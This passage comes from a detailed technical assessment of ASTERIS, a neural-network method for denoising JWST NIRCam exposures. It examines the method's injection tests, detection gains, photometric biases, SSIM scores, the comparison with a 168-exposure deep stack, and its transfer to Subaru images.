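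The network is unlikely to have memorized noise on a large scale. Each patch appeared only about ten times in training, with different exposures and orientations, and the 12 JOF filters in the training data contain some 245 million pixels. Two of the field's wide filters, F200W and F356W, are missing from the training list, probably because they have only 12 exposures each. Every distant-galaxy candidate had to appear in F356W with an S/N above 2, a condition that a memorized noise peak in another filter would meet only by chance.

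These arguments do not measure the effect of memorization. A direct test would be to train a new network without programmes 1210 and 3215, run it on the JOF and compare its detections with the original network's. If memorization were important, sources found only by the original network should also tend to be absent from independent images of the field.

The table also lists only 15 exposures for F277W in the JOF, one fewer than two separate sets of eight require. If one exposure went into both sets, the network would have learned to keep part of that exposure's noise. Any effect on the long-wavelength network is probably small, since this is one filter among many.

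### Fewer or more than eight exposures

ASTERIS requires an even number of exposures, which suggests that the U-Net halves the exposure dimension once. Guo and colleagues chose eight because deep JWST surveys typically use nine pointings and larger cubes need more memory. They trained a second version that accepts four exposures for wide surveys, which take fewer exposures of each field.

At 90 per cent completeness, the four-exposure version improved the detection limit by 0.7 magnitudes, and the standard eight-exposure version improved it by 1.0. By the square-root law, the four-exposure version would match the depth of a plain stack of about 15 exposures, and the standard version would match a stack of about 50.

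The difference in gain fits Guo and colleagues' explanation that four exposures give the network less to compare. If the network only cleaned up the average, the gain should be roughly the same in both cases, since each is measured relative to its own stack. Noisier targets could also have made the smaller version harder to train.

The researchers made a closer comparison with eight F090W exposures of a crowded field. In one run, they averaged the exposures in pairs and gave the four results to the four-exposure version. In the other, they gave all eight unaveraged exposures to the standard version, which found more of the real sources. Both runs used the same data, so averaging first seems to discard useful information. However, the two runs also used different networks, and the comparison covers only one field.

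When there are more than eight exposures, astronomers can average them in groups and use the averages as inputs. Guo and colleagues recommend groups of similar depth. They divided 24 exposures into eight groups of three and 168 into eight groups of 21, and also tested numbers that do not divide evenly. Unequal groups reduce sensitivity somewhat, because averaging the groups equally gives too much weight to exposures in the small ones. The last column of the table shows how much noisier a plain average of the groups is than an average that weights all exposures equally.

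| Exposures | Inputs | Most even grouping | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 pairs, 1 single | 4.6% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 pair, 7 singles | 2.7% |
| 12 | 8 | 4 pairs, 4 singles | 6.1% |
| 21 | 8 | 5 groups of three, 3 pairs | 1.9% |
| 24 | 8 | 8 groups of three | 0 |
| 168 | 8 | 8 groups of 21 | 0 |

Even 6.1 per cent is only 0.06 magnitudes, so uneven grouping is a minor concern. Large groups are a more serious concern because averaging 21 exposures cuts the random noise by a factor of 4.6 but leaves errors that repeat between exposures. After normalization, those errors are up to 4.6 times as prominent as in single exposures from the same field. Faint galaxies also stand out more, so both the sky and the noise differ from the training data. Grouping extends ASTERIS to deeper images, but the gain measured with eight single exposures may not carry over.

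### Why copies create false sources

Guo and colleagues strongly advise against copying exposures to reach the number the network needs, because copied noise produced the false sources described earlier.

Noise alone lifts a given pixel above 2σ in about 2.3 per cent of exposures. The chance of this happening in all eight is less than one in ten trillion if the exposures are independent, but stays at about 2.3 per cent if they are copies of one exposure. With copies, noise would lift about 370 pixels in a 128 × 128 patch above 2σ in every frame.

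Using copies of several exposures instead of just one reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The noise in the average of eight independent exposures is 0.35σ. With two copies each of four exposures it is 0.5σ, with four copies each of two it is 0.71σ, and with eight copies of one it is σ. The noise bumps in these three cases are therefore 1.4, 2 and 2.8 times as strong as in the training data. For this reason, it is better to combine seven exposures into four inputs for the smaller version than to duplicate one to make eight.

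### Public code and data

The Python code is on GitHub. The public archive Zenodo holds the version of the code used for the paper, demonstration data, the Subaru images and the trained networks for both telescopes' cameras. The JWST exposures are in the telescope's public archive, MAST, and the list of candidate galaxies is a data file published with the paper. Astronomers can run the trained networks on their own NIRCam exposures without repeating the 26-hour training. For another instrument, Guo and colleagues recommend training a new network on that instrument's data. An independent group could also use the same files to retrain ASTERIS without the JOF exposures.

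## Tests with artificial sources

Guo and colleagues added artificial stars of known position and brightness to real exposures, then searched for them to measure how many sources ASTERIS finds and how many false detections it produces. Astronomers routinely use this method, called source injection, to establish detection limits.

### The injection experiment

The researchers added artificial sources to a background of real sky and noise. They took the 168 GLIMPSE exposures through F115W from detector A3, masked the visible sources, and chose one empty patch of 128 × 128 pixels, about 5 arcseconds on a side. They then drew eight of the exposures at random and added 25 point sources to them, using the shape predicted by STPSF, a computer model of JWST's optics. They repeated this 2,000 times, for a total of 50,000 sources.

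The sources range from magnitude 27.5 to 31.5, or 36 to 0.9 nanojanskys. Their distribution follows a cubic curve fitted to the sources detected in the JOF through the same filter. Each set of eight exposures went through the usual clipping and normalization before ASTERIS processed it.

Source Extractor then searched every method's output using the same settings. It reported a source wherever at least eight connected pixels lay more than 0.5σ above the background. A detection counted as true if it lay within 0.04 arcseconds (one pixel) of an injected source, and as false otherwise.

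A threshold of 0.5σ is so low that Gaussian noise alone lifts 31 per cent of empty pixels above it, or about 5,000 pixels in each patch. Guo and colleagues chose it to pick up as many sources as possible, so that completeness would not depend on a strict cut. It also produces many false detections, especially in the plain stack.

The matching radius is only one pixel, so a noise bump has just a 0.5 per cent chance of matching one of the 25 sources. But if noise shifts the measured centre of one of these sources by more than a pixel, the test counts both a missed source and a false detection. This probably penalises the plain stack more than ASTERIS, since noisier images give less accurate positions.

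### Completeness, purity and F-score

Let TP be the number of true detections, FP the number of false ones and N the number of injected sources. Then

completeness C = TP/N, purity P = TP/(TP + FP), and F = 2CP/(C + P).

The main text correctly defines purity, P, as the ratio of true detections to all detections. The supplement describes it as the ratio of false detections to all detections, which is 1 − P. Under the supplement's definition, a perfect method would have a purity and an F-score of zero.

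The F-score is the harmonic mean of completeness and purity, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. If a program finds 90 of 100 sources and reports 10 false ones, all three scores are 0.9. If it finds the same 90 sources but reports 60 false ones, completeness stays at 0.9, purity drops to 0.6 and the F-score drops to 0.72.

Purity depends on how many sources a field contains, but completeness doesn't depend much on it as long as the sources don't overlap. At 90 per cent completeness and purity, a patch with 25 sources yields on average 22.5 true detections and 2.5 false ones. With the same noise, a patch with five sources would yield 4.5 true detections and 2.5 false ones, a purity of 64 per cent. The comparison between methods is fair because they all searched the same patches, but an astronomer cannot assume the same purity at a given magnitude in another field.

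### The gains

Guo reports how much fainter the sources can be before each score falls to 0.9. The table gives these gains in magnitudes. The 0.3 in the last row and the entries 0.9 and "more than 0.5" come from subtracting the published figures.

| Score that falls to 0.9 | Noise2Noise over co-addition | ASTERIS over co-addition | ASTERIS over Noise2Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.1 | about 1.0 | 0.9 |
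| Purity | more than 0.5 | more than 1.5 | 1.0 |
| F-score | 0.3 | about 1.7 | 1.4 |

The often-quoted gain of one magnitude is in completeness. The F-score gain is larger, at 1.7 magnitudes, because the low detection threshold produces many false detections in the plain stack, which lower its F-score at magnitudes where it still finds most of the real sources. A stricter threshold would have improved the stack's purity, so the F-score gain depends heavily on the detection settings.

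Noise2Noise raised the S/N measured in apertures above that of the plain stack but hardly improved completeness. Guo and colleagues conclude that this S/N reflects how an image looks more than how many sources astronomers can find in it.

ASTERIS also recovered more true sources than Gaussian smoothing, BM3D, BM4D and Neighbor2Neighbor. The paper plots F-scores against magnitude for these four methods but doesn't give their detection limits.

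The researchers repeated the experiment in a larger, more crowded F115W field, masking the bright sources before counting detections, and reported similar gains. This version is closer to real use, partly because the small patch in the earlier experiment is exactly the size of the training patches, whereas the network processes much larger patches in science images.

### How much the 2,000 sets have in common

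The 2,000 sets share many exposures, so they are not statistically independent, although Guo and colleagues describe them that way. Each set contains eight of the same 168 exposures, and each exposure appears in about 95 sets. At most 21 sets could be drawn without reusing an exposure, and about a third of all pairs of sets have at least one in common. Guo and colleagues cite some 6 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of exposures in support of independence. The correct number is 1.3 × 10¹³, but neither number would make the sets independent.

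This reuse has a limited effect on the precision of the test, provided that the sources land at new positions in each set. The circular aperture used to measure them covers about 38 pixels, so some 425 separate apertures fit in the patch. The 21 separate sets therefore provide roughly 9,000 independent samples of noise for 50,000 sources. Spread over 16 quarter-magnitude bins, 9,000 samples would be enough to measure a completeness of 90 per cent to within 1 or 2 percentage points.

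Using a single patch is a more serious limitation. All 2,000 sets show the same 26 square arcseconds of sky, through one filter and on one detector. Any structure fixed on that part of the sky, such as a smooth foreground, appears in every set. Drawing more sets from it would not show how the gain varies from place to place, though the crowded field provides one more sample.

The patch may also contain real galaxies too faint for the mask. If ASTERIS detected one, it would count as a false detection, possibly in hundreds of sets. The plain stack would miss the same galaxy more often, so it would have fewer of these false detections. This effect could make the measured purity of ASTERIS too low.

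### Easier than real sources

The injected sources are isolated points. Real faint galaxies are often slightly extended, which spreads their light over more noisy pixels, and some overlap with neighbours. The completeness measured with point sources is therefore an upper limit for most galaxies of the same total brightness.

The artificial sources are also unusually consistent across exposures, because Guo and colleagues added them after resampling, at the same position and with the same shape in all eight. A real star's signal passes through the detector, stripe correction, alignment and resampling, each of which can change it slightly. Since ASTERIS relies on what the exposures have in common, perfectly repeated sources should suit it well. The plain stack benefits too, because misalignment blurs its sources, so it is hard to predict how more realistic sources would change the gap between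 the two methods. Injecting sources before alignment and resampling would show how the gap changes.

The description of the experiment does not mention the photon noise of the sources themselves. Leaving it out would be a smaller simplification. It would make the noise about a tenth too low at magnitude 27.5, but the difference would be negligible at magnitude 31, where the sky contributes far more light than the source.

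### Does the threshold favour ASTERIS?

Source Extractor's threshold is a multiple of σ, which is smaller in a smoother image. If a program reduced the noise by a factor of 2.5 without changing the sources, a threshold of 0.5σ would correspond to 2.5 times less light. The lower threshold is reasonable if the denoised image is more accurate. But a program that only flattened the background would also lower the threshold, and could gain completeness by letting more noise through.

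One can check this by comparing the methods' completeness at equal purity. This means adjusting each method's threshold until all have the same fraction of false detections, then counting the true ones. Vaheb and colleagues did something close to this when they capped false detections at 1 per cent.

Guo and colleagues did not adjust the threshold to equalize purity. With identical settings, ASTERIS had both higher completeness and higher purity than the plain stack, so it did not gain completeness by accepting a larger share of false detections. Raising the stack's threshold until its purity matched would also remove some real sources, so the gap in completeness at equal purity would probably be wider than one magnitude.

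### The missing matched filter

A filter made from JWST's PSF could narrow the gap again, but the comparison did not include one. By default, Source Extractor smooths an image with a small general-purpose kernel before searching it. The paper lists the threshold and the minimum number of pixels, but not whether this smoothing was on. Even if it was, the kernel was not tailored to JWST's PSF.

A matched filter would reach at least 0.4 magnitudes deeper than an aperture if a fifth of a star's light falls in its brightest pixel and the noise is independent between pixels. For a star of total light T and noise σ per pixel, the filter's S/N is at least 0.2 T/σ, while an aperture of 38 pixels that encloses 80 per cent of the light gives (0.8/√38) T/σ ≈ 0.13 T/σ. Correlated noise would reduce the advantage. Source Extractor looks for eight connected pixels instead of measuring an aperture, so the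 benefit for detection could be larger or smaller.

A matched filter is already optimal for isolated points in white Gaussian noise, so any gain over a properly filtered stack would have to come from structure in the noise, which ASTERIS is supposed to exploit. The published gain of one magnitude combines that gain with whatever the baseline lost by not using the best filter. Running the same 2,000 sets through a matched filter would separate the two without new observations.

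### Does ASTERIS blur the image?

Guo and colleagues ran PSFEx, which reconstructs the PSF from the sources in an image, on the output of each method. They averaged the light in rings around the PSF's centre to get a brightness profile, then compared each profile with that of the plain stack using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value for ASTERIS was 0.9. For Noise2Noise it was below 0.05, which they interpret as a loss of resolution.

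A p-value of 0.9 means that if the two profiles came from the same distribution, a gap at least this large would arise 90 per cent of the time. This is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the profiles are equal, because a test with little data can also give a high p-value when a difference exists. With 20 values in each profile, for example, the cumulative distributions would have to differ by about 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring points on a smooth profile are closely related.

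The procedure detected blurring by Noise2Noise, so any blurring by ASTERIS is probably milder. An estimate with an error bar, such as a PSF core 1 ± 2 per cent wider than in the plain stack, would be more informative because astronomers could judge whether the blurring matters for their purpose.

Measuring the width separately for bright and faint sources would also help. PSFEx normally relies on well-measured sources, which in this experiment are the bright ones. Their brightest pixels bypass the network, whereas almost all the light from the sources that ASTERIS adds passes through it. The measured profile may therefore provide little information about those added sources.

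Tests with point sources cannot show whether the network preserves the shapes of galaxies. In the Noise2Astro simulations, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly all the light of smooth galaxies, but the radii they fitted were typically 16 per cent too small when the images had Poisson noise. A network could similarly make a small galaxy look like a star without changing its total brightness.

### Brightness

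To test the brightness measurements, Guo and colleagues placed an aperture of radius 0.14 arcseconds at the known position of each of the 50,000 sources and compared the measured magnitude with the injected one. They found no systematic error and slightly better precision than in the plain stack for faint sources.

Measuring at known positions is a good choice because it includes the sources that Source Extractor missed. If the network had erased many faint sources, their apertures would contain too little light, and the average would be too low. However, the paper does not state how large an error could have gone undetected in this test.

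Magnitudes also work poorly for very faint sources, because noise can make a measured flux negative, and a negative flux has no magnitude. By the JWST sensitivity figures quoted earlier, a source of magnitude 31.5 has an S/N of only about 0.8 in a stack of eight exposures, so about a fifth of the fluxes measured at that magnitude would be negative. Leaving those measurements out makes the remaining sources look too bright and less scattered than they are. This bias affects the plain stack more because it has more noise. Comparing fluxes instead of magnitudes would avoid the problem.

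ASTERIS reduced the errors in brightness only slightly. If they had fallen in line with the one-magnitude improvement in the detection limit, the scatter at a given magnitude would have shrunk by a factor of about 2.5. An image can apparently reveal fainter sources without a matching gain in the precision of their measured brightness.

### Why empty sky can mislead

For a plain average or a fixed smoothing filter L, the scatter between apertures on empty sky is a sound measure of the uncertainty of a faint source's brightness. The processed image of a source s with noise n is L(s + n) = L(s) + L(n), so the noise term is the same with or without a source. (The source's own photon noise is extra, but small for faint sources.)

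A neural network is nonlinear, so the noise in its output depends on the true signal. The earlier example, in which one pixel in 100 holds a 3σ source and the rest are empty, shows how large this effect can be. The results below are averaged over all possible noise values for a denoiser that processes one pixel at a time and returns the mean of the possible true values.

| | Empty pixel | Pixel with a 3σ source |
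|---|---|---|
| Before denoising, mean and scatter | 0 ± 1σ | 3σ ± 1σ |
| After denoising, mean and scatter | 0.02σ ± 0.10σ | 1.5σ ± 1.1σ |

The denoiser identifies most empty pixels and sets them close to zero, which reduces their scatter tenfold. It classifies a pixel with a source as either "empty" or "source" depending on the noise, so the scatter there is slightly larger than before denoising. Dividing the source's typical brightness by the empty-sky scatter would give an S/N of about 15, but dividing it by the actual scatter at the source gives 1.3.

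ASTERIS combines many pixels and eight exposures, so its output should vary much less than this, and the brightness test found no loss of light like the one in the table. But any denoiser that shifts doubtful pixels towards the level of blank sky will tend to make blank sky look less noisy than it is. Precision improved slightly while detection improved greatly, which is consistent with this effect. The effect matters for the galaxy search because Guo and colleagues took their uncertainties from empty parts of the denoised images.

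Independent work confirms that a smooth background is a poor guide to accuracy. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, BM3D left about one-seventeenth as much scatter in the background as Noise2Void did, but its squared error over the whole image was about 7 times as large, and it left smudges. *Denoising the Deep Sky* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial stars in real telescope images, where traditional denoisers sometimes produced the smoothest backgrounds but flattened the peaks of the stars, which made the measured fluxes less accurate.

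### Measuring the true uncertainty

Astronomers can measure the uncertainty directly by injecting a source of fixed brightness into many different samples of real noise, running the whole procedure each time, and recording the measured flux. The difference between the mean measured flux and the injected flux is the bias, and the standard deviation of the measurements is the uncertainty for a source of that brightness. With 200 repetitions, the standard deviation is accurate to about 5 per cent.

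Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aperture Photometric Accuracy of Point-spread-function-deconvolved Astronomical Images*, used 200 noise realizations of one simulated star to test a different nonlinear process, the removal of the telescope's blur. An established version of the algorithm overestimated the star's flux by about 2 per cent, and their modification reduced the error to 0.6 per cent. When they smoothed the image first, they generally recovered the flux better if they added the filtered-out "noise" back at the end, evidently because it contained some of the star's light. One could easily check ASTERIS in a similar way by subtracting the denoised image from the plain stack and averaging the difference at the positions of the injected sources. If the network removes only noise, the average should be close to zero.

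The experiment with 50,000 sources already contains the data for a full table of uncertainties. For each magnitude, the table would list the scatter of the measured fluxes beside the scatter on empty sky. If the two agreed, astronomers could keep using empty apertures to estimate uncertainties; otherwise, they could use the ratio as a correction factor, at least for point sources in similar data.

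Real sources can provide a second test when a telescope has observed them repeatedly. Chen and colleagues measured the same galaxies in two exposures and divided the difference in flux by the uncertainty expected before denoising. Without denoising, the distribution of these ratios had a width of about 1, as it should. Limiting Noise2Void's negative values restored the typical flux of faint galaxies but left the width at about 1, so the brightness measurements had not become more repeatable. Only the further training on pairs of exposures narrowed the distribution, to a width of 0.42 for the faintest galaxies.

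Chen and colleagues point out that agreement between exposures is not enough by itself. A program that halved every flux would also halve the differences between exposures. The 168 GLIMPSE exposures would allow a stronger version of the test, because they can be divided into 21 separate sets of eight. ASTERIS could measure each real galaxy once in each set, and comparing the average with the deep stack would show whether it was right.

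Bias can also vary with wavelength. Chen and colleagues found that, after the additional training, the typical ratio of denoised to original flux ranged from about 0.85 in the blue filters to 0.98 in the red ones. Astronomers classify galaxies as red or blue by comparing filters, and denoising changed the class of 18 per cent of the galaxies in one sample. The ASTERIS brightness test used only the F115W filter, so it does not rule out a similar difference between filters. Such a difference would alter the colours that astronomers use to estimate distances.

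Vaheb and colleagues limit their claims to detection and do not recommend their denoised images for precise photometry without separate validation. *Astronomical Image Denoising Using Dictionary Learning* (2013) notes that astronomers generally take their final brightness measurements from the original data, because denoising can weaken sources. Astronomers using ASTERIS could likewise find sources in the denoised image and measure them in the plain stack, where the uncertainties are well understood. They would keep the gain in detection, but many of the newly found sources would have too low an S/N in the plain stack for a useful colour measurement.

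## Tests against deeper images and on a second telescope

The artificial sources were isolated points, so tests with them do not show how ASTERIS treats real galaxies, which vary in shape and often overlap. A much deeper image can stand in for a complete list of the real sources in a field, which nobody has. Guo and colleagues gave ASTERIS eight GLIMPSE exposures and compared the result with an ordinary stack of all 168 exposures of the same field. By the square-root law, the deep stack has 4.6 times less noise than a stack of eight and reaches 1.65 magnitudes fainter. A faint smudge in the denoised image should become clearer in the deep stack if it is a galaxy, and should usually disappear if it is noise. For each filter, the eight exposures came from detectors whose GLIMPSE images in that filter were not used in training.

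### Eight exposures against 168

The main comparison uses a crowded field near a bright source, in the F115W filter. Source Extractor searched every image with the same settings. The table gives the counts Guo reports in the journal version.

| Image | Sources | Share of the deep stack's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stack of 8 exposures | 50 | 30% |
| ASTERIS on the same 8 exposures | 97 | 57% |
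| Ordinary stack of 168 exposures | 169 | 100% |

ASTERIS recovered almost twice as many of the deep stack's sources as ordinary stacking did, but missed 72 of them. The manuscript gives slightly different counts, with 168 sources in the deep stack and 93 recovered by ASTERIS (55 per cent). With this many sources, the random uncertainty of each percentage is about four points, which is too small to explain the gap between the two methods. The result could differ in a field with fewer bright neighbours.

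The counts also allow a rough check on the one-magnitude gain in completeness found in the tests with artificial sources. If the number of detectable sources grows by the same factor with each magnitude of depth, the rise from 50 to 169 over 1.65 magnitudes implies a factor of 2.1 per magnitude. At that rate, an increase from 50 to 97 sources corresponds to a gain of 0.9 magnitudes. The agreement is encouraging because these are real galaxies whose signals passed through the detector, calibration and resampling.

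Guo and colleagues do not report how many ASTERIS detections were absent from the deep stack, so the published counts are not enough to calculate the purity. It would be 97 per cent if ASTERIS produced 100 detections in total, and 61 per cent if it produced 160. They write that they verified the matched sources as true, but in this test a source counts as true because it has a match. The results from artificial sources may not apply here, because uneven light around a bright source could cause false detections that are rare on empty sky. Most unmatched detections would probably be false, since the deep stack should reach about 0.7 magnitudes fainter than ASTERIS does with eight exposures.

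The deep stack is also an imperfect reference. GLIMPSE took only 168 exposures through this filter, so the deep stack includes the eight test exposures. A 3σ noise peak in the average of the eight contributes 3σ × 8/168 = 0.14σ to the deep stack, or 0.65 times the deep stack's own noise. If Source Extractor used the same threshold as in the earlier tests, 0.5 times the noise, some noise peaks could be detected in the deep stack and wrongly counted as real sources. Comparing with a stack of the other 160 exposures would avoid this problem and increase the reference's noise by only 2.5 per cent.

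Comparison with a deeper stack cannot reveal errors that repeat at the same place on the sky. The telescope's optics surround a bright star with faint spikes and knots, which stay in place from one exposure to the next unless the telescope rotates. ASTERIS and the deep stack could both show such a knot, and the comparison would then count it as a recovered source.

In a crowded field, some noise peaks lie close to a real source by chance. Astronomers can estimate how often this happens by shifting one list of detections by an arcsecond or so and matching the lists again. Any matches that remain are accidental. Guo and colleagues do not describe such a check for this field or give the matching radius they used there.

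They also compared the brightness of the matched sources and found that ASTERIS preserved it. The published plot compares ASTERIS with the ordinary stack of the same eight exposures, not with the deep stack. It could reveal a large loss of light, but it is a weak test of precision because the two images start from the same noise. A source with an S/N of 5 in the ordinary stack has a brightness error of about 20 per cent, and a denoiser that corrected this error would match the ordinary stack less closely than one that left it in place. Plotting both images' measurements against the deep stack would show which are more accurate. If the plot includes only sources found in both images, it also omits the extra sources found only with ASTERIS.

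### All 168 exposures

Guo and colleagues then ran ASTERIS on all 168 exposures, averaged in eight groups of 21. Source Extractor found 229 sources in the result, 60 (35 per cent) more than in the ordinary deep stack. They conclude that ASTERIS can find additional sources in existing data.

No deeper image of the field exists to check the extra sources. The ordinary stack of 168 exposures was the reference for the first test, but it cannot confirm these sources because they are by definition missing from it. An F115W image one magnitude deeper would take about 250 hours, 6.3 times the existing 39 hours of exposure. Matching the first test's margin of depth would take 21 times the existing exposure, or more than 800 hours.

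The increase is also smaller than the one from eight exposures. Even if all 229 sources are real, the increase from 169 corresponds to a gain of 0.4 magnitudes instead of 0.9, using the same factor of 2.1 per magnitude. One possible reason is that the faintest sources overlap, so the count no longer grows as fast with depth. Another is that repeating errors are more prominent in averages of 21 exposures than in single ones. We can't separate these two effects using the published counts.

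Astronomers can still test the extra sources with existing data. They could split the 168 exposures in half, run ASTERIS on each half and see which sources appear in both. Each half would be only 0.4 magnitudes shallower than the full set, and the random noise in the two halves would be independent. They could also look for the same sources in GLIMPSE's F150W and F200W images, which have 96 exposures each. Most galaxies emit light over a wide range of wavelengths, whereas a noise peak in one filter should have no counterpart in another. A missing counterpart would be less conclusive than a match, because some galaxies are much fainter in one filter than in another.

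### Structural similarity

To test whether ASTERIS preserves the shapes of galaxies, which source counts do not show, Guo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from 2004 that engineers use to compare a processed photograph with a reference. The reference is again the stack of 168 exposures.

SSIM compares two images in small windows and averages the results. In one window, let m₁ and m₂ be the mean brightnesses of the two images, v₁ and v₂ their variances, and c the covariance, which is large when the same pixels are bright in both. Then

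SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂)],

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and images with nothing in common score about 0.

In a close-up of a spiral galaxy's faint outer arms in F090W, SSIM rose from 0.37 for the ordinary stack of eight exposures to 0.67 for ASTERIS. SSIM rose from 0.59 to 0.81 for a gravitationally lensed arc in F115W, which is the image of a distant galaxy stretched by the gravity of a massive object in front of it. Guo reports similar improvements for a group of faint, diffuse galaxies in F444W but gives no SSIM values for them.

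The measure does reward smoothness. If the two images have the same mean brightness and the constants are negligible, the formula reduces to 2c/(v₁ + v₂). The table applies this to several hypothetical images of the same spiral arms. "Contrast" is the difference between bright and dark parts, relative to that difference in the reference image, which has no noise in this example.

| Imaginary image | SSIM |
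|---|---|
| Full contrast, no noise | 1.00 |
| Half contrast, no noise | 0.80 |
| Full contrast, noise as strong as the arms' own variation | 0.67 |
| One-third contrast, no noise | 0.60 |
| Full contrast, noise 1.85 times as strong as that variation | 0.37 |
| No arms, no noise | 0 |

An image that shows the arms at half their true contrast gets a higher SSIM score than one that shows them at full contrast with some noise. An image without any arms scores 0, so smoothness alone does not raise the score. The increase from 0.37 to 0.67 therefore shows that the ASTERIS image has structure in the right places, but not that the arms have the right brightness.

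The constants can further favour smooth images. In a window of nearly empty sky, both variances may be smaller than k₂, which brings SSIM close to 1 for any smooth image. Guo and colleagues reduced this effect for the arc by restricting the calculation to the region inside a brightness contour. The effect may remain in the close-up of the spiral arms, which may include darker sky between them. Guo and colleagues do not state the constants or the window size, which another group would need to reproduce the scores.

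In simulations by Chen and colleagues, BM3D reached a misleadingly high SSIM of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for Noise2Void, even though it produced smudges and a larger squared error. Chen and colleagues conclude that such scores can favour overly smooth images and that astronomers need to test brightness measurements directly.

Without a smoothed version of the ordinary stack for comparison, the SSIM scores cannot establish that ASTERIS preserves faint structure better than a simple filter does. If the arms are much wider than the one-pixel Gaussian described earlier and the noise is independent between pixels, smoothing alone could raise the score from 0.37 to about 0.8, even allowing for the noise left in the deep stack. Correlated noise would lower this estimate, and smoothing would degrade a narrow arc more than broad arms.

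Brightness profiles are a more direct check. Guo and colleagues plotted the brightness along a line through each of the three objects for the ordinary stack, ASTERIS and the deep stack. If ASTERIS had flattened the arms strongly, its peaks would be too low and its gaps too bright. But a single line through each object is a small sample. A fuller test would plot every pixel in the region against the same pixel in the deep stack and fit a straight line. An ordinary stack preserves contrast on average, so a shallower slope for ASTERIS than for the ordinary stack would mean it had flattened the structure.

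### A programme outside the training data

The objects discussed so far all come from GLIMPSE, which also supplied much of the training data. Guo and colleagues therefore applied ASTERIS to the Mega Science survey (programme 4111), which they had not used for training. Its exposures are shorter than GLIMPSE's, and most of its filters are narrower.

The supplement includes colour composites and single-filter images before and after denoising. They show that the network runs on data from a new observing programme without obvious failures. Guo says they also verify that ASTERIS finds additional sources in existing data, but they do not, because the comparison has neither a deeper image nor a count of detections.

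Programme 4111 has 16 exposures in F090W and eight in each of its other 12 filters. To test repeatability, astronomers could split the F090W exposures into two sets of eight, process each set with ASTERIS, and count how many sources appear in both results. For the other filters, they could check whether sources also appear at neighbouring wavelengths.

### The Subaru test

JWST images have a sharp, steady PSF and a dark background. To test whether ASTERIS also works on images taken through the atmosphere, Guo and colleagues used MOIRCS, the near-infrared camera and spectrograph on the Subaru telescope. They took eight three-second exposures through the Ks filter and compared the results with a stack totalling 2,088 seconds. This stack has 87 times the exposure time of the test images, so by the square-root law it reaches 2.4 magnitudes fainter, a larger difference in depth between input and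 reference than in the GLIMPSE test.

They first applied the network trained on JWST images to Subaru images. It reduced the noise but also produced several sources that were absent from the deep stack. They then used the same training procedure to train a new network on Subaru images taken through the Ks filter and two narrow filters near the same wavelength. This network recovered faint sources with few false ones. The paper gives no counts for either network, so the only evidence of improvement is a visual comparison of one group of sources. The figure's caption mistakenly says that both networks were trained on JWST data.

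The false sources have several plausible causes besides the atmospheric scattering and turbulence that Guo and colleagues name. One is the width of stars in pixels, the units in which the network processes images. The core of JWST's PSF in F115W is about one pixel wide in the processed images, while the 0.7-arcsecond blur at Subaru covers about six of MOIRCS's own pixels, which are roughly 0.12 arcseconds wide. The JWST network was therefore trained on stars much narrower, in pixels, than those in the Subaru images. The two sets of images also went through different resampling software, so the blotches in their noise can differ in size and shape.

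The learned prior may also contribute to the false sources, because it can leave noise bumps in images that are emptier than the training data. Deep JWST exposures contain many galaxies just below the noise, whereas a 24-second stack from the ground should contain few. One could separate these causes by blurring JWST exposures to match the resolution of the Subaru images, adding more background noise and retraining the network. If the retrained network still produced false sources in Subaru images, differences in the noise pattern or the number of sources would be more likely explanations.

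The test suggests that the method transfers between instruments but the trained network does not, so Guo and colleagues recommend training a new network for each instrument. Training requires 16 exposures per field, which ground-based infrared surveys often have because the bright sky forces them to take many short exposures. Each new network also needs its own test, since the gain of one magnitude comes from JWST images and may not apply elsewhere. The Subaru result covers one field, one filter and one camera.

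Vaheb and colleagues also found that the gains depended on the instrument when they adapted other denoisers, with smaller gains on ground-based images than on Hubble images. They conclude that adapting a network without clean images works best when the network was first trained on similar data. Guo and colleagues had a better result at Subaru, but they trained on pairs of exposure sets, which provide more information than the single images Vaheb and colleagues used.

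### Tests by other groups

Searches of preprints and the web up to early December 2026 found no published results from anyone outside the ASTERIS team who had run the program, so all its performance figures come from its developers. Ten months is a short time for an independent study, though the public code and trained networks remove most of the practical obstacles.

Vaheb and colleagues criticize the data and computing that ASTERIS needs, but they tested Restormer, on which its design is based, rather than ASTERIS itself. Restormer has about 25 million adjustable settings, compared with one million for their preferred U-Net, and took more than 83 hours to train, compared with just under four. On simulated images with clean targets, Restormer reached a mean squared error of 10.8 and the U-Net 35.4, so the larger network was more accurate in this test. Whether that gain justifies the extra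 computing depends on how much data a survey has to process. The training times do not apply directly to ASTERIS, whose developers used different data and hardware.

Astronomers who search for distant galaxies have not yet tested the ASTERIS detections either. *EPOCHS-DR2 I* (2026), a survey of about 700 square arcminutes of JWST images, compares its most distant candidates with those from 11 earlier papers, and the ASTERIS paper is not among them. The list covers only a selection of earlier work, so the omission is not a judgement on the method.

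Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed independent test of a similar denoiser, Noise2Void, on real survey images. For galaxies between magnitudes 21.5 and 23 in one filter, the distribution of the ratio of denoised to original brightness peaked at 0.36, which makes a typical galaxy appear 1.1 magnitudes too faint. Limiting the network's negative values moved the peak to 0.98. After further training on repeated exposures, the median ratio for the whole sample was 1.03.

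They also tested whether the denoised brightnesses improved a scientific measurement. The D4000 index compares a galaxy's light on either side of a wavelength of 4,000 ångströms (0.4 μm, before cosmic expansion stretches the light) and indicates the age of its stars. In a sample of 5,664 galaxies, denoising reduced the scatter of the index by 33 to 37 per cent, depending on how they defined it. Denoising also lowered the median by 7 per cent, which they attribute to the uneven loss of light between blue and red filters. Among the 755 brightest galaxies, the scatter fell by 12 to 15 per cent and the median by about 2 per cent.

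These numbers show that a denoiser can make a measurement more consistent while shifting its average, and that the shift can be larger for faint galaxies. They do not predict the errors of ASTERIS, which learns from sets of exposures instead of single images. Comparing colours before and after ASTERIS, with the deep GLIMPSE stacks as a reference, would show whether it causes a similar shift. GLIMPSE has 168 exposures in each of F090W, F115W and F444W, so other groups could make this comparison without new observations.

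## The search for very distant galaxies

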